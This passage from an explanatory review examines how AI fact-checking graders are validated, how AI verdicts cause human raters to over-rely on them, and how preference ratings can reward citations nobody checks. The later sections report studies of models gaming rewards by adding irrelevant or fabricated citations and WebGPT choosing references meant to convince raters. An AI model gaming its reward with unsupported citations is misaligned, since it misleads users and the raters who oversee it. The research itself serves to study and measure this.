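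The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the published error rates. Across the four models that OpenAI compared, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as incorrect. On a typical sample of those claims, people who accepted everything would disagree with the grader on at most 12.9%. To reach 25% disagreement, they would also have to reject claims that the grader accepted, amounting to at least 12% of the sample. That would be surprising if the grader finds more errors than people do. The system card doesn't describe the sample, but OpenAI may have deliberately chosen claims that were more likely to be wrong, or the people may have rejected many true claims.

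This check concerned the grader for real ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI reports no similar check for the o3 grader it used on public test questions.

Later system cards use other kinds of test. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on real conversations in which users had flagged a false statement, according to *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's newsletter post about the system card. The post points out that this gives a new model a small advantage, because an existing model had already failed in those conversations. A user's flag is evidence that something went wrong in the old answer, but it doesn't show that a grader has judged the new one correctly.

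Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on sets of factual questions without web search, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Each response was graded as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main score was correct responses minus incorrect ones. When questions have short, known answers, a grader only has to compare a response with an answer key, which is much easier than checking a claim on the open web. However, a model that does well on such questions may still include false details in a long answer.

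### Comparisons with experts in 2026

More recent studies address Marcus's objection by comparing graders with specialists. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had domain specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from AI answers about politics and current events, and more senior experts settled the specialists' disagreements. An AI judge that could search the web matched the final labels on 74% of about 300 test claims.

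The specialists agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). They mostly agreed on the facts but differed on how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts can reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires.

The AI judge was more reliable when it accepted claims than when it rejected them. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the specialists had called true. They found that the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous in 60% of cases. For example, one answer said "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

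That 60% is less favourable to the judge than it looks. Raters were supposed to mark claims "false" only for clear contradictions and to mark ambiguous claims "true", so under the project's rules the judge was wrong to reject the ambiguous ones. Wilde and colleagues don't say how many of the cases were ambiguous and how many were clear errors that the specialists missed.

The test claims also seem to have been unusually hard. When the researchers ran the judge on answers from four current models, it marked between 0.85% and 4.3% of claims as false. If it made mistakes as often on ordinary claims as on the test, it would have marked far more as false. Its accuracy on ordinary claims is therefore probably well above 74%, but the test does not measure it.

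In Huang and colleagues' study, PhD-level specialists working alone correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 planted claims, which had known answers. The paper's breakdown of who was right on each claim implies that an AI agent running on GPT-4.1 got about 73% of the same claims right. The agent was right and the specialist wrong on 28% of the claims, and the reverse was true on 16%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

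But 120 of the 143 planted claims were false, so a checker that rejected every claim would have scored 84%. An agent could beat the specialists on this set just by rejecting more claims. The full test set of 621 claims is more balanced, with about 60% supported. The table compares four checkers on the full set, all running on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
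| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% |

SAFE, which had seemed superhuman on biographies, did slightly worse here than a checker that called everything "supported". GPT-Researcher, a research agent the researchers adapted for checking, erred in the opposite direction, accepting nearly all true claims but also many false ones for which it had found only loosely related material.

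DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat inflated. The researchers used earlier runs of the same agent to challenge the benchmark's labels, and experts changed a label when they found the agent's argument convincing. The researchers acknowledge that this can gradually fit a benchmark to one agent's style of reasoning. DeepFact-Eval also did well on two older datasets, with accuracies of 84.6% and 82.0%. These estimates rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after a review of its disagreements with the original labels, although, as in the relabelling studies, such a review can only raise a score.

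The more thorough method, DeepFact-Eval, is also expensive. It cost about $1.16 per claim, nearly half of what Niwa and colleagues paid for one person's verdict. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### When people judge the grader's own evidence

Many studies validate a grader by showing people only the evidence it found. This saves time, but those people can't tell whether the grader missed a better page. Niwa and colleagues' recheck of their labels has the same limitation.

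In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers judged 300 claims using up to ten search results and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages. They could not run their own searches or use their own knowledge. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 between VeriScore and human annotators, close to the 0.30 among the annotators themselves. According to the paper, the two figures may be close because the annotators relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results.

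*LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by language models, also showed experts the AI judge's verdict before asking whether they agreed. They agreed with about 88% to 94% of the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts, but less often with "refuted" verdicts. A "refuted" verdict requires evidence that contradicts the claim, which can be hard to distinguish from evidence that doesn't mention it. In a sample with 33 verdicts of each kind, the experts labeled only 24 claims as refuted. They might have disagreed more often if they hadn't seen the judge's verdicts first.

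Overall agreement also depends on how many of the sampled claims are labelled "supported". In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, people confirmed 97% of the grader's "supported" labels and 65% of its "unsupported" ones. At those rates, overall agreement is 81% if the sample is split evenly between the two labels, and about 94% if 90% of the labels are "supported", which is more typical of a good model's answers. Even at 94% agreement, about a third of the errors the grader reports would be false alarms.

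Results can also depend on which model does the grading. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared two biotechnology students with two AI judges on 100 outputs about biomedical claims. All four followed the same criteria, but one AI judge had very low agreement with both students about the verdicts. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5.2 applying a stricter standard for what counts as overstated. A developer who changes graders between two versions of a product could therefore conclude that the product has become less accurate when the new grader is just stricter.

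### Where graders go wrong

Huang and colleagues found that graders that rely on search extracts often label a claim unsupported when the search fails. The evidence for a technical claim may be spread across a long paper, with no sentence that states it directly. A search can also lead a grader to label a false claim supported by returning an unreliable page that agrees with it. Findeis and colleagues note that their tool relies on the language model to judge search results and does not separately check whether the information is reliable.

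Little-known subjects make both problems worse, because there are fewer pages about them and fewer reliable ones to correct a bad one's errors. In *LLMpedia*, the grader could neither confirm nor refute 30.5% of the claims. Some of those are surely true, so a grader with only two labels, "supported" and "unsupported", would penalise a model for writing about subjects that the web covers poorly. People face the same shortage of evidence, but an expert may know of a book or archive that a search engine does not cover.

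A grader model may accept a false claim because it learned the same falsehood in training as the model it is grading. The risk is greatest when a model grades its own answers, as o3 did in OpenAI's tests. In those tests, o3 made over five times as many factual errors as GPT-5-thinking. If o3 missed some of its own mistakes, the true gap was even larger, so this bias would not explain GPT-5-thinking's advantage. The bias would be more serious if a developer used a new model to grade both itself and an older one. Using a grader from another company should help, although models trained on the same web pages can still share a mistake.

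## Evidence, explanations and AI verdicts as aids to the rater

Software can combine human raters and factuality graders by sending each claim to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly, or by showing raters some of the grader's work before they decide. Jain and colleagues tried both methods on their 1,918 sentences from Gemini answers. An AI system with web search matched the gold labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for majority votes.

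Raters can over-rely on an AI system, following it when it is wrong and doing worse than they would without it, or under-rely on it, failing to benefit when it is right. The two can cancel out in an overall accuracy figure, so the most useful studies report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Routing by confidence

The AI system was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked much like SAFE, but also selected quotes as evidence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 33 runs remained and 20 of them gave the verdict "accurate", confidence was 61%.

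Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters. That sent 280 sentences, or 14.6%, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The combined accuracy follows from these figures:

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy on all sentences + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

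= 87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%.

This only works if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people don't make mistakes on the same sentences. Even perfect raters would have raised the combined figure only to 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person would have checked them. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may make the result look slightly better than it is, though a range of other thresholds worked too.

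The gold labels are a bigger worry, because they came from people. The raters' lead on the 280 sentences is about 30 sentences. If the crowd agreed with a wrong gold label and the AI didn't, correcting the label narrows the lead by two sentences. About 15 such labels, 5% of the 280, would erase it. Seo and colleagues found that 6.7% of labels in similar datasets were wrong, and errors are probably more common on hard sentences. Errors would matter this much only if they mostly favored the raters, and nobody has checked whether they do.

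### Ten conditions

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They could show or hide each part of the AI's output. For the claim that a tablespoon of honey has about 20 calories, a rater might see the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | The queries "calories in honey" and "tablespoon of honey calories", with short extracts from the pages they returned |
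| Evidence | Two or three word-for-word quotes that the AI selected, with links |
| Reasoning | "Several sources give a figure of over 60 calories" |
| Judgement | "Inaccurate" |
| Confidence | "Low (58%)" |

Each rater was in one of ten groups, which averaged 72 people. One group had no aid, another saw only search results, and a third saw search results and evidence. Six saw various combinations that included reasoning, judgements or confidence. The last group saw a "debate" between two complete AI fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All raters could do their own research, and the instructions warned those with an aid that it could be wrong.

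| Aid | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

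The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for unaided raters in one place, but 67.3% fits the breakdown in the last two columns.

Evidence was the only aid that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. It improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong, even though the quotes in those cases came from a run that had reached the wrong verdict. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgements helped more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, raters were about 16 points less accurate than with no aid. Also showing the AI's confidence did not prevent this drop.

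The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, meaning that if the aid had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 2.3% of the time. With nine aids tested, the chance that at least one would look this different by luck could be almost one in five. The over-reliance on reasoning with judgements had a p-value below 0.001, so luck is a poor explanation for it.

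Raters in the debate group did slightly worse than those with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so a better debate might help more.

Bonuses for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without an aid, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements still did much worse when the AI was wrong. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to fully explain over-reliance.

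### Practice or more time

The researchers ran the evidence condition again to collect enough ratings for majority votes. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were 75.1% accurate and the majority vote was 84.5% accurate. Combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters were used instead.

Some of the two-point gain may come from practice, because the raters who saw evidence had more of it. The unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, while this run was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the ten-group experiment, where aided and unaided people worked during the same period, evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by six points, which is equivalent to about 0.9 points over the full set.

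A later wave compared practised raters with and without help. Unaided individuals matched the gold labels on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. With routing, combined accuracy was 90.3% for unaided majority votes and 90.5% for majority votes with evidence, so evidence no longer made a real difference. Showing raters everything, including judgements and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

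Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the pace of work changed too.

| Wave | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|
| First, unaided | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Ten groups | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Evidence, repeated | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| Last, four groups | 13.0 | 4.6 |

Raters in the last wave spent almost twice as long on each sentence as those in the first, which could explain better verdicts without any gain in skill. But three of the four groups in the last wave had an aid, and every aid slowed raters down. The paper does not report the unaided group's time per sentence separately, so it is unclear how much longer that group took than the first wave.

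In the bonus experiment, raters with a bonus also worked more slowly, yet unaided accuracy on the hard sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. That suggests time alone does little to improve accuracy. However, unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong did rise with a bonus, from 61.4% to 67.1%. Other changes could matter too, since some raters had worked on other teams' factuality tasks and the least able may have dropped out. To separate practice from time, researchers would have to give new and experienced raters the same number of minutes per sentence.

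Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. The first wave's majority vote was 80.6% accurate according to the main text and 84.7% according to the appendix. The last wave's was 85.8% accurate, so accuracy rose by either about five points or about one.

### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with much weaker AI. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 people through Prolific, 16 for each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims as true or false, and half the claims were false. They came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool others. The explanations came from the version of ChatGPT available in mid-2023, which was given the same ten Wikipedia paragraphs that some participants saw.

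| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | Not stated |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | Not stated |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than if they had guessed. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, would miss this and choose explanations because they were faster. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so accepting every one would have been more accurate than the people who read its explanations were.

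People who resisted a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim said, in flowery language, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so raters would have fewer warning signs when a verdict is wrong.

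When the explanation was wrong, adding the passages to it raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, still below the 54% for passages alone. Si and colleagues say in their introduction that the combination significantly reduced over-reliance, but they report a p-value of 0.15 in their results. With only 16 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, ran a larger comparison with 162 people. Participants checked facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. A third of the participants had the full article, a third the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third an explanation from a language model.

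| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted (70% were correct) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | About 9% | About 16% | About 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the overall accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30% share of wrong answers. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with explanations caught only about half as many wrong answers as people with passages. Irons and colleagues confirm in a separate test that people with explanations were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either of the other groups.

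People shown passages had the opposite problem and rejected about one correct answer in six, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm it. Under-reliance appeared mainly with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article. The kind of aid made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts such as a location.

The explanation condition was a harsher test than an ordinary AI check because the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. Despite the instruction, some of the model's explanations stated that the answer was wrong. The result shows how people respond to an AI that argues for one side while appearing neutral. An AI instructed to find errors would probably mislead them less often.

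### Explanations with the evidence at hand

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers gave 208 people eight claims each. Every claim came with an AI verdict, a confidence percentage and two evidence documents that participants could open on the same screen. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third saw no explanation.

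| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used it when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. They made people less likely to open all the evidence, but almost everyone looked at some of it. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Some said that comparing the evidence with the explanation helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

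The studies compared different things, which explains much of the disagreement. Si and colleagues compared people who saw ChatGPT's verdict with people who did not. In Warren and colleagues' study, all three groups saw the verdict, so their experiment could test whether an explanation adds to over-reliance but not whether the verdict itself causes it. Even without an explanation, people used wrong verdicts more than a third of the time, but there was no group without verdicts for comparison.

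The two studies also gave participants different choices. Si and colleagues' participants had to answer "true" or "false", while Warren and colleagues' participants chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", so those with doubts could reject the AI's verdict without working out the right answer. Warren and colleagues introduced this wording because people in early trials had concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. Their result may not carry over to rating work if raters have to enter a verdict.

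The evidence was also easier to use in Warren and colleagues' study. Participants had two documents and explanations that referred to specific passages in them, whereas Si and colleagues' participants had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words. Warren and colleagues' results are a good reason to put evidence on the same screen as the verdict, but they don't show that displaying the verdict is harmless.

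### Summaries in place of web pages

AI can also shorten the evidence without giving a verdict. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) had 200 crowd workers rate 120 political statements on PolitiFact's six-level scale. Half could open full web pages, and the other half saw summaries of the same pages written by a small language model, Llama 3 8B.

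Individual workers chose the same level as PolitiFact 31% of the time, whether they saw full pages or summaries, compared with about 17% for guessing. Collecting 600 ratings took 23.7 hours of work with full pages and 20.5 hours with summaries, so workers with summaries could complete about 15% more in the same time. They also agreed with each other more.

The study gives limited reassurance about summaries because most workers read little of either version. In about 86% of cases, they opened only one link per statement, the minimum. Both groups also saw the same titles and short extracts before clicking, so someone who judges from an extract will do equally well with either version. Roitero and colleagues did not compare accuracy on faithful and faulty summaries. If a summary drops a qualifier, every worker who reads it gets the same wrong impression, which could raise agreement without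 raising accuracy.

### Verdicts invite acceptance

The most plausible explanation for these results is that raters given evidence still have to decide for themselves, while raters given a verdict can simply accept it. Irons and colleagues connect this with research on automation in other fields, which shows that automating the collection of information usually helps people, but automating the decision makes them less engaged and worse at noticing errors.

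Other experiments fit this account. In *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, wrong labels from a language model misled crowd workers, who also rated statements as more truthful when they saw AI-generated information. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested AI fact-checks on readers of political headlines. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that the AI was good at identifying false headlines, but its fact-checks did not consistently help people tell true headlines from false ones. In some cases, people trusted true headlines less or believed dubious ones more.

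Several results do not fit so neatly:

- **A bare judgement.** Raters who saw only the AI's overall judgement in Jain and colleagues' study did not show significant over-reliance, although a verdict should invite acceptance with or without reasons. With confidence added, the effect was significant, but only just (p = 0.042). The difference between the two conditions is too small to show that a bare judgement is safe.
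- **Two opposing verdicts.** Debate did not cause over-reliance, and neither did explanations for both sides in Si and colleagues' study. With two verdicts, a rater has to choose, so this fits the account if it is limited to a single verdict. But choosing between two arguments is not the same as checking facts. Many of Si and colleagues' participants went by which side sounded more convincing, and ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim.
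- **Raw search results.** These also leave the decision to the rater, yet they did not help. Evidence seems to help only after someone has selected the useful parts, which gives the AI some influence over the result.
- **Practised raters.** Evidence stopped helping in Jain and colleagues' last wave. If its main benefit is to save people from searching badly, those who have learned to search well would gain little from it.

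Selected evidence could still mislead raters. Warren and colleagues warn that quotes taken out of context could be highly persuasive. Some of their participants trusted evidence more because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Jain and colleagues' quotes did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, but that AI's task was to find the truth. None of these experiments tested quotes deliberately chosen to mislead.

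Whether an aid saves time also depends on what it is compared with. In the studies by Si and Irons, raters worked faster with explanations or passages than when they read long texts. In Jain and colleagues' study, every aid slowed raters down. Raters without an aid could stop searching whenever they liked, so an aid gave raters more to read.

### When to show the verdict

Whether a verdict helps depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share p of the claims, and raters are right with probability r when the AI is right and w when it is wrong, then

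rater's accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w.

In the ten-group experiment, r was 79.3% and w was 64.0% for search results and evidence, while r was 86% and w was 45% for evidence with reasoning and judgements. The table applies these values to three sets of claims.

| | AI right on 60% | AI right on 75% | AI right on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Rater with evidence | 73% | 75% | 78% |
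| Rater with evidence, reasoning and judgements | 70% | 76% | 82% |

On claims that are hard for the AI, raters do best with evidence alone. On easy claims they do better with the verdict, but the AI alone does better still, so showing raters the verdict gains little at any level of difficulty. The calculation assumes that r and w stay the same on easier claims, although people would probably do better on those. Still, Jain and colleagues found that giving raters different aids at different levels of AI confidence did not improve on using a single aid.

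Showing the AI's verdict is more harmful when the rater's job is to check the AI grader. If raters accept most of the grader's mistakes, their agreement makes it look more accurate than it is, as may have happened in *LLMpedia*. A safer form would show only the evidence, record the rater's verdict, and then reveal the AI's so that the rater can reconsider any disagreement. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance, but did not test that order on their own raters.

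## How unchecked citations affect preference ratings and training

In preference comparisons, raters judge whole answers, often without opening the sources. Developers then train models to write answers like the ones raters preferred, so missing a bad citation can teach a model to produce more of them. The same mistake made while labelling a single claim spoils only that label.

### From a glance to a reward

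Suppose two AI systems answer the parent's question about honey and coughs in four factual sentences each.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 3 | 8 |
| Citations that support their sentence | 3 | 2 |
| Sentences with full support | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Someone who opened every link would probably choose A. A rater in a hurry sees eight links against three and may think B is better researched. If 65 out of 100 raters choose B, the reward model's formula gives a difference in scores of

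r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62.

If the raters had checked the links and only 25 had chosen B, the difference would be ln(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10, and training would push the language model towards answers like A.

A reward model that is given only the text of the answers can't distinguish a supporting link from a useless one. But over thousands of comparisons, it can learn that raters tend to prefer answers with more links. The language model can then raise its score by adding links, which is easier than finding pages that support its claims. Direct preference optimization has the same weakness because it learns from the same comparisons.

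### Votes in Search Arena

The largest body of evidence on such choices comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to a public website asked anything they liked, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and could vote for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models and about 70 languages.

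The researchers checked the citations in about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request, such as factual lookup and analysis. They downloaded the cited pages and used a Gemini model to split each answer into claims and label every claim-citation pair "support", "irrelevant" or "contradict". Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then estimated how differences between two answers related to the votes.

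| An answer with more of this than its rival | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 |
| Citations | 0.21 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant |

On the usual scale for such models, a coefficient of 0.29 means that a lead of one unit in the normalised number of supporting citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations also raises it to 57%. There may have been too few contradicting citations to measure an effect, so the result for them doesn't show that voters overlook them.

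When Miroyan and colleagues inspected the citations labeled "irrelevant", they found links to unrelated pages, but also claims that subtly departed from what the source said. A voter could have opened one of those sources, seen that it covered the right subject, and reasonably missed the discrepancy. The similar coefficients therefore don't prove that voters ignored the links.

The votes also can't show that citations caused the preference. Systems that retrieved more web material tended to write longer answers with more citations, and voters may have liked the extra content. The people who chose to vote may differ from other users, and their choices were partly a matter of taste. In a check of 100 comparisons without ties, three experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ding and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of a causal effect.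 Even randomly chosen citations raised trust, but the researchers measured trust in one answer at a time.

The correlation is a problem for training whatever its cause. A reward model fitted to these votes would learn to associate irrelevant citations with winning answers, and a language model trained with it could then add such citations without the extra content that voters may have wanted.

### Researchers who prefer fewer citations

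*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found different results for scientific questions. It analysed two existing sets of comparisons in which the human judges could consult the cited sources. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation and the other measured features stay the same.

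| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 12,249 | 169 |
| Judges | 102 researchers | A pool of 31 PhD annotators |
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

Diversity here means how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources. If p_i is the share of citations that go to source i, then

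diversity = −Σ p_i log₂(p_i).

Eight citations to eight different papers score 3, while eight split evenly between two papers score 1. The judges therefore seem to have disliked answers that repeatedly cited the same few papers.

This explains part of the apparent conflict with Search Arena. An answer that cites an additional paper usually gains in both diversity and total citations, which have opposite effects. An answer one standard deviation ahead on both would lose roughly 2 points in SciArena and gain about 5 in ResearchQA. Miroyan and colleagues did not separate the two features, so their positive coefficient for citations may partly reflect a preference for diversity.

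Access to sources doesn't explain the rest well, because users could also open the web addresses in Search Arena's answers. The type of question doesn't explain it well either, because the link between citations and votes in Search Arena was strongest for requests for analysis, which resemble scientific questions more than most other requests do.

Expertise could matter, since researchers may find repeated citations distracting or know which papers are worth citing, but neither study compared experts and non-experts on the same answers. How the systems obtained their sources is at least as plausible an explanation. Extra citations often meant that a system had searched more widely in Search Arena, but not in SciArena, where both answers in a pair drew on the same set of retrieved papers.

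Hou and colleagues' result shows that experts don't simply reward answers for having more citations. But they did not check whether the citations supported the claims, so the result does not show that experts reward answers for having citations that do.

They also had four language models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. On SciArena, greater diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with people. The effect of the total number of citations ranged from no significant change with two models to a drop of 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained as a reward model. On ResearchQA, none of the four penalised mismatched references as strongly as people did.

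The researchers then damaged the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers. Scrambling the words in titles or changing publication years lowered all four models' chances of choosing the answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper, lowered them by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two models. Developers who replace raters with such models could therefore filter out references that look wrong while still rewarding ones that look correct but link to the wrong paper.

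### Which statements people want cited

Preferences also affect where a model puts its citations. For *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (Ando and Harada, 2026), 402 people chose which of two Wikipedia sentences should have a citation, and the final dataset has 2,596 such pairs. All the sentences came from passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged with a problem, such as vague wording or a missing medical source.

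People most wanted citations for medical statements, which they chose over each other category in 57% to 76% of comparisons. They chose sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time and sentences with personal names only 51.7% of the time, although Ando and Harada also describe names as something for which people typically want a source.

All 11 language models tested chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to the human rate. Most models chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" more often than people did, probably because their training data included that tag. The best model matched the human choice on 62.7% of pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair, and two people might not agree much more often.

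Ando and Harada then trained five models on half of the choices, using direct preference optimization. Relative to the starting point, agreement with people rose by 9% to 12% for three models and fell slightly for the other two. The training taught the models where people want citations, but not how to find sources that support the sentence. Unless someone checks that the sources support the claims, such training could lead models to add more unsupportive citations to medical claims, where people most want a source to rely on.

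### Fabricated citations at each stage of training

If training rewards the appearance of evidence, models should fabricate more references after that training than before it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this with 12 freely available models that answered 900 legal, medical and scientific questions. The models came in families, each with a base model that had only learned to predict text and three versions from later stages of training.

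When the prompt asked for at least two citations, an estimated 74% of the trained versions' answers contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with 34% for a neutral prompt and 45% for a prompt that asked for a longer answer. Length therefore explains only part of the increase. In the three base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1% when the prompt asked for citations, but a fourth base model, added later, fabricated more.

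The increase with training is less striking because only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% of the final versions' answers. Most of the increase came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before they learned from preference comparisons. Preference ratings are therefore unlikely to be the main cause in these models, unless the example answers already reflected the same preference for citations.

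Naboulsi also built a simple judge that scored answers on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible. It preferred the final version of a model to its base version in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so nearly all of the preference came from the number of citations. Rewarding models for the number of sources they cite, without anyone opening those sources, would therefore favour the models that fabricate more.

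Naboulsi concludes that fabrication may be a response to reward, but that the study does not prove it, because a model that was simply following a request for citations would produce the same results. Proving it would require changing the reward during training. The fabrication rates are also approximate. In a hand-checked sample, the automated checks caught 78% of the fabricated references, and 22% of the references they flagged were not fabricated. One person did all the hand labeling.

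### Quoted evidence in WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, open pages and save passages as references, so that raters could judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of them. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

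Raters preferred the system's answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. With its citations removed, they preferred its answers to the most popular answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure whether their system made up fewer facts than GPT-3 in its long answers, because raters struggled to spot subtle errors. They also warned that their method encouraged the model to pick references that would convince raters, even if these did not fairly represent the evidence. One answer included the claim, taken from an unreliable website, that the power of thought can make a wish come true. A rater who checked only the quoted passage could have judged this claim fully supported.

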